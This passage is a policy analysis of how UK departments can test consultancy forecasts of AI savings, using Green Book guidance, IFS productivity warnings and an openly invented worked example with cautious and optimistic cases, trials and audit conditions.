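Suppose a department plans a £10 million system that will take two years to build and then save £5 million a year. At the top of both ranges, the system would cost £30 million and take just over three years to build. It would then need six years of savings to cover its cost, instead of two.

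HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) gives generic percentages for cost and time but none for benefits, the part of AI forecasts that has proved least reliable. Few departments have the records to work out their own. If the system's savings also fell short by the 39–56% that McKinsey found for IT projects, it would need 10 to 14 years to pay for itself.

Officials may reduce the adjustment as they remove risks, for instance by testing the software with an old case system before signing a contract. This is sensible, but it gives a team that wants approval a reason to claim it has removed risks.

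Under the *Green Book*, officials must also separate cash-releasing benefits from other benefits, and they must not use effects on GDP to choose between options. A claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy therefore does not belong in the case for buying a particular tool.

### The productivity forecast already inside the budget

The Treasury kept the £45 billion out of departments' budgets, but those budgets still depend on a productivity forecast. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute, compared the 2025 spending plans with the government's promises for public services. For the government to fulfil both, productivity would have to grow by 1.0% a year, according to Healthcare Management's *Public service plans dependent on big productivity gains, says IFS*. Productivity grew by 0.7% a year between 2009 and 2019, and by 0.2% a year between 1997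 and 2019.

The IFS estimated that the chancellor would have to add £9 billion to budgets if services achieved half of the planned gain, and £18 billion if they achieved none. The larger sum is more than the £15 billion margin that the OBR reported a year later.

The alternative to adding money is to provide less. IFS researchers warned in *Promising to do more with less has obvious attractions* (Civil Service World) that cutting administrative budgets could reduce the quantity or quality of what the civil service provides, which would not raise productivity.

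In the November 2025 Budget, the chancellor halved planned real growth in day-to-day spending for 2028–29 and 2029–30. The government described the difference as extra efficiency savings, on top of already ambitious plans, according to the IFS's *The public finances* (2025). The change was worth about £4 billion in 2029–30, a third of the extra headroom the chancellor gained in that Budget, City AM's *‘Fiscal fiction’* reported. Nobody had to say where the savings would come from until the 2027 Spending Review. In Civil Service World's *Budget 2025* (2025), Ben Zaranko of the IFS wanted ministers to name what the state would stop doing or start charging for, instead of "waving a magic wand".

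Before the October 2026 Budget, the IFS warned in *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions* (Harvey-Rich, 2026) that the problem was growing. It expected the new chancellor to be tempted by still more efficiency savings and argued that departments' existing plans should take priority. Snape (2026), in *Public service spending*, pointed out that slower spending growth and new commitments were also putting pressure on budgets. The OBR calculated that higher inflation since the Spending Review had cut the real value of the original spending limits by £7 billion a year.

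The plans have some basis, since departments reported beating their savings target for 2025–26, though nearly half of those savings did not come from efficiency. The Treasury now expects every department to become at least 1% more efficient each year and will publish targets every two years, according to its *Departmental Efficiency Plans*.

The IFS saw AI as a reason for some optimism, but ministers can easily go further and assume it explains the whole gap between 0.2% and 1.0%. A budget can then depend on an AI forecast that no Treasury document mentions.

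### An illustrative department

The following figures are invented. A department spends £1 billion a year on 25,000 staff, and a consultancy tells it that AI will save 20% of that, or £200 million a year. Officials test the claim by estimating each step between the software and the saving, once cautiously and once optimistically:

| Step | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the tool | 50% | 80% |
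| Share of their time it saves | 5% | 15% |
| Share of that time converted into cash or extra work | 50% | 70% |
| Value before costs | £12.5 million | £84 million |
| Cost per year | £5 million | £10 million |
| Net gain per year | £7.5 million | £74 million |
| Share of the £200 million | 4% | 37% |

Even with a generous figure at every step, the department gains little more than a third of what the consultancy promised. That gain is also unlikely, because all three percentages have to be high at once. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of being that high, all three would be that high in only one case in 125. In practice the chance is somewhat better, because a tool that saves more time also attracts more users.

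Officials can check the result against the record by applying McKinsey's capture rate of 10–20% for data analytics in European governments. This gives £20–40 million, which falls between the two calculations and is far below £200 million. The check is rough because the rate is unaudited and covers a different technology.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence:

- **Use.** The software's own logs are better than a survey.
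- **Time saved.** This needs timed work by staff chosen at random to have the tool or go without. The cautious 5% is 22 minutes a day, close to what British Copilot users reported, so it is not especially pessimistic. The optimistic 15% is over an hour a day and would probably require agents or a redesigned service.
- **Conversion.** Officials need to know what happened to caseloads, overtime and vacancies in an office that has had the tool for a year. If no such office exists, they need a manager's written plan for the freed time.
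- **Cost.** A supplier's quotation is a start. The cautious figure works out at £400 for each user, which is unlikely to pay for connecting the tool to old systems. If the cost tripled, as the top of the Treasury's range for capital costs allows, the cautious case would lose £2.5 million a year.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time in the cautious case shows how much each affects the net gain. Raising time saved from 5% to 15% increases the gain from £7.5 million to £32.5 million. Raising use to 80% increases it only to £15 million, and raising conversion to 70% increases it only to £12.5 million. Time saved has the widest range, so a trial that narrows it improves the forecast most.

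For a budget, conversion matters more. The table counts extra work as a gain, but a finance director who has to cut spending can count only cash. If none of the time saved becomes cash, the department spends £10 million a year more in the optimistic case than it would without the tool.

Officials can also ask how bad an input would have to be before the project stopped being worthwhile. The Treasury calls this threshold a switching value and includes it in its *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*. In the cautious case, the project breaks even if the tool saves 2% of users' time, about nine minutes a day, or if the department converts only 20% of the time saved. Saving nine minutes a day looks achievable, but the 20% is harder to judge because hardly any government has measured conversion.

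### Matching the weight to the decision

The same forecast can be good enough for one decision and useless for another, depending on how much the department loses if it is too high and how quickly the department can change course.

| Decision | Loss if the forecast is too high | Evidence to ask for | Figure to use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a budget in advance | Worse services, or a bill for the Treasury | Lower spending already in the accounts | Nothing yet |
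| Planning staff numbers | Too few staff, and months to recruit more | A year of results from the department's own offices | About 310 posts |
| Buying on a long contract | Years of paying for unused licences | Usage logs | 12,500 users |
| Funding a trial | The cost of the trial | A believable reason why the tool might work | A possible £74 million a year |
| Setting strategy | Effort spent on the wrong services | Which services handle large volumes of similar work | Which services to start with |

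If the Treasury cut the department's budget by £200 million and AI saved £7.5 million, managers would have to find the other £192.5 million, the cost of about 4,800 posts at £40,000 each.

A serious argument for cutting budgets before the savings appear is that managers seldom give money back voluntarily, so without a smaller budget the time AI frees may go to other work. Budget cuts did shrink the civil service after 2010, but they would do so with or without AI, and a minister who makes them should defend them as cuts rather than as AI savings. A middle course is to reduce the budget in stages, each after the previous year's accounts show the saving.

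In the cautious case, AI would free £12.5 million of staff time, equal to about 310 posts, or 1.25% of the workforce. Most organisations lose a far larger share of their staff each year, so managers could leave some vacancies open and start recruiting again if work piled up. The consultancy's forecast implies 5,000 fewer posts, which would probably require redundancies that a department can't easily reverse.

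A department that expects 80% of its 25,000 staff to use an AI tool might buy 20,000 licences on a five-year contract. If only half the staff use it, 7,500 licences sit idle. At £500 per licence per year, that wastes £3.75 million a year, or almost £19 million over the contract. The department can instead start with fewer licences and an option to buy more, even if the price per licence is higher. The *Green Book* tells officials to allow for the cost of moving to another system when an IT contract ends, which matters a great deal when better AI models appear every few months.

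**Funding a trial.** A weak forecast can justify a trial because the department risks so little. Suppose officials believe there is only a one-in-ten chance that the optimistic case is right, and that otherwise the tool will save nothing. They have three choices:

1. Introduce the tool everywhere. One time in ten the department gains £74 million a year, and nine times in ten it wastes £10 million. On average it loses £1.6 million.
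2. Run a £1 million trial first and introduce the tool only if it works. On average the department gains £6.4 million in the first year after the trial.
3. Cut the budget by £74 million now and introduce the tool. Nine times in ten the department ends up £84 million short, including the cost of the tool.

The calculation assumes that the trial gives the right answer, which a survey of enthusiastic volunteers would not do. With a good trial, the second choice is worthwhile even though the forecast is probably wrong. The *Green Book* recommends pilots to reduce uncertainty and describes real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to change a plan as evidence comes in.

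Planners can use task ratings to choose where to look first, and estimates of potential to decide what to prepare, such as linked registers or cleaner data, which would be useful under most assumptions about AI. Problems arise when someone copies the sum of money from the strategy into a spending plan.

### The cost of too much scepticism

A department can also lose money by ignoring a forecast that turns out to be right. If the optimistic case is correct and the department waits two years to act, it forgoes £148 million, almost 150 times the cost of the trial. That loss is likely to go unnoticed, because auditors investigate failed systems but seldom investigate savings that nobody attempted. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a failed system than a missed saving.

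Some older forecasts were too low, such as the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for hospital records. AI is also improving quickly, so a department that tested an assistant in 2024 and found it poor at data analysis should test a current one before deciding against using AI for that work.

Productivity growth above forecast would also have a large effect on public finances. The OBR calculated in 2025 that an extra half a percentage point of growth in productivity would leave borrowing about £50 billion lower by 2030–31. Healthcare Management reported that IFS researchers argued productivity gains are one of the few ways for public services to meet growing demand without ever higher taxes.

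Forecast savings should be discounted less when the forecaster supplies better evidence, so that a saving backed by a randomised trial and a signed plan for the freed posts counts for nearly its full value. Under a flat discount, officials would soon learn to inflate their claims. If the Treasury counted only 10% of every forecast saving, an official who carefully forecast £10 million would get credit for £1 million, while a colleague who claimed £100 million for the same project would get credit for £10 million.

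### What to require of a commissioned forecast

A department that pays for a forecast can write its conditions into the contract. The department in the example should accept a headline only if it is about as specific as this:

> By March 2030 the tool will be worth £7.5 million to £74 million a year, most likely about £31 million, after running costs of £5–10 million. This estimate compares offices that have the tool with similar offices without it. The department paid for this forecast, and the forecaster does not sell the tool. Internal auditors will compare the two groups of offices in autumn 2030.

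The most likely figure uses the midpoint of each input: 65% of staff, 10% of their time, 60% conversion and a cost of £7.5 million. The forecaster should state each input separately and say how much of the gain is cash. If officials later find that only 40% of staff use the tool, they can then recalculate the total.

As well as the final number, the forecaster should predict how many people will use the tool after one year and after two. The department can then agree in advance that officials must revise the final number or stop the project if early use falls short, as it did with Verify.

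Estimating what would have happened without the tool requires some offices to wait for it. These offices must be chosen before the rollout begins, preferably at random. The costs should include training, checking the tool's output, connecting it to older systems and leaving the contract.

As well as naming the funder, the department should ask whether the forecaster hopes to sell the work that follows, and whether the department's own staff need the project to go ahead, as Verify's forecasters did.

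The later check is the condition most likely to be dropped, because by 2030 the minister, the project manager and the consultants may all have moved on. The department should choose the auditor and set aside money for the check before it publishes the forecast. It should also obtain the consultants' full working spreadsheet and hold back part of their fee until someone outside the firm has used it to reproduce the headline figure.
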